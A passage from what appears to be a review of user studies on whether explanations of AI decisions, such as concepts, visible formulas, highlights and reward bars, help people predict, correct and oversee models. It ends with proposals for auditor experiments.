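Bogani and colleagues draw three conditions from the two tasks. People should be unsure of the answer, since otherwise they have little reason to look at the concepts. The concepts should be easy to identify, like a striped chest rather than an "operational tone". People also have to be willing to interact with the model.

These conditions are sensible, but two tasks aren't enough to establish them. The bird task was less familiar than the email task, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text, so any of these differences could explain the different results. Testing the first two conditions separately would require at least an unfamiliar task with vague concepts and a familiar one with clear concepts.

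The email task also favoured the concepts by leaving out senders' addresses, which the researchers removed because the model had no concept for them. A suspicious address is one of the best signs of fraud, so an office worker who can see addresses in a real inbox might need the concepts less.

### A formula that people could see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a different kind of readability in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The two formulas made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

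The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see this formula were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version, and their price estimates were no more accurate. Most people would have done better by accepting the formula's price.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

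In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before the formula was introduced, and the difference disappeared. This suggested that those who saw the formula had been too occupied with its numbers to notice the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supported that explanation. Without a warning, people were again worse at correcting the formula's mistakes if they could see it. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula did no detectable harm.

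The formula met most of the conditions for a good explanation. It was short and faithful, and its quantities were what their labels described. But it lacked coverage, because it did not work for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the display didn't include a warning about this. An operator watching a time to contact may need a similar warning when the road is icy. The experiments also suggest asking operators for their own judgement first, where there is time.

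Longer calculations are harder to follow even when people can see every step. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would output, and how the output would change if the input changed slightly. People became less accurate as the number of operations rose. In the apartment experiments, people also had the most trouble predicting the output of the visible eight-feature formula, and those who saw it made the least accurate estimates.

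### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who are about as good at a task as the system is. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, which was close to people's accuracy when working alone.

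The system's recommendation and a confidence score were enough to help people do better than both unaided people and the system alone. On the beer reviews, people with this help scored 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the system. Also highlighting the words that had influenced the system did not change the score significantly (88%).

Two opposite effects offset each other in the average, as in the example of the two loan officers. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious and people learned to be wary.

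The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, but they didn't make significantly better decisions.

The highlights came from a separate, after-the-fact method, and a person wrote the explanations for the logic questions, so neither kind of explanation was an intermediate quantity. The results are therefore better evidence about the persuasive effect of giving reasons than about concepts that a system decides from. They still set a demanding baseline, because anyone who claims that concepts help should show that they help more than a confidence score. Bogani and colleagues compared concepts with a bare label, so their study doesn't show whether concepts meet that baseline.

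### Predicting an agent's next move

Each case in those experiments was independent of the others, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent that makes a series of decisions in a simple war game. At each of 14 points, the agent chose which of four parts of the map to attack. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI, predicted each choice, then saw the choice and an explanation of it.

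One group saw bars showing the named parts of each action's value, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. Another saw saliency maps for those values. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Bars appeared to help more than maps. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. These predictions reflected random moves that the agent made only in training, so the bars had let people with no training in AI find a fault in its forecasts.

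Better descriptions didn't lead to reliably better predictions. Which group did best varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. For one decision, 77% of participants failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally. For three others, people with both explanations predicted worst, and people with neither predicted best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

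The bars helped people understand this agent's general habits more than they helped them predict a particular move. This result is more encouraging for developers than for a driver who has to decide whether to take over.

People's judgement of an agent also depends on which moments they see. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed people short video summaries of agents with different strengths and weaknesses in a video game. Summaries of only good moments, or only bad ones, gave people wrong expectations. Summaries that mixed situations the agent met often with ones it rarely met gave them a more accurate picture. A carmaker's selection of well-explained braking decisions could mislead an overseer in the same way, even if every explanation were faithful.

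### Studies with experts

Almost all of these participants were laypeople. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also tested people with expertise in dermatology, who classified images with a concept bottleneck. About half of the experts' changes corrected an error, and the rest were made to see how the model would respond. The experts made fewer changes as the session went on, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the experts had learned how the model behaved. Boredom is another possible explanation, though in a separate study laypeople kept making more changes when the model's concepts were inaccurate.

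Bogani and colleagues point out that the expert study had no group that worked without the model, saw only the label, or saw fixed concepts. The study therefore shows how experts use concepts, but not whether concepts improve their diagnoses. The study with laypeople, which used the card game blackjack, gave some evidence that changing concepts helps, mainly when the model is inaccurate, but it had only 13 people in each group.

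In a 2023 experiment by Das, Chernova and Kim, people played two games alone, then with concept-based explanations, and then alone again. The explanations improved their later play. Each group had 15 people, and the experiment tested concepts as a way to teach a skill rather than to help someone supervise a system.

### People the experiments leave out

Most of the evidence comes from online workers who spent a few minutes on a task with little at stake. Bogani and colleagues paid each participant £1.30, with a £5 bonus for the five most accurate in each group. A doctor who reviews one system's suggestions every day for a year could learn its weaknesses far better than these participants did, or could stop reading the concepts. Six concepts are also far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird dataset, and people would probably ignore most of a list that long.

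None of these experiments involved an auditor or a person contesting a real decision, and results from online workers may not carry over to either. Someone refused a loan knows things the lender doesn't, such as how long they have lived at their address, while participants in these studies knew little about the items beyond what was on the screen. An auditor can compare thousands of cases and rerun the system, which no participant could do.

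Researchers could fairly easily test whether intermediate quantities help applicants and auditors find errors. They could put one wrong entry into each applicant's file, show some applicants only the total score and others the subtotals, and count how many in each group find the mistake. They could also plant a fault in a model, have auditors examine it with or without access to its intermediate quantities, and record how many find the fault and how long it takes.
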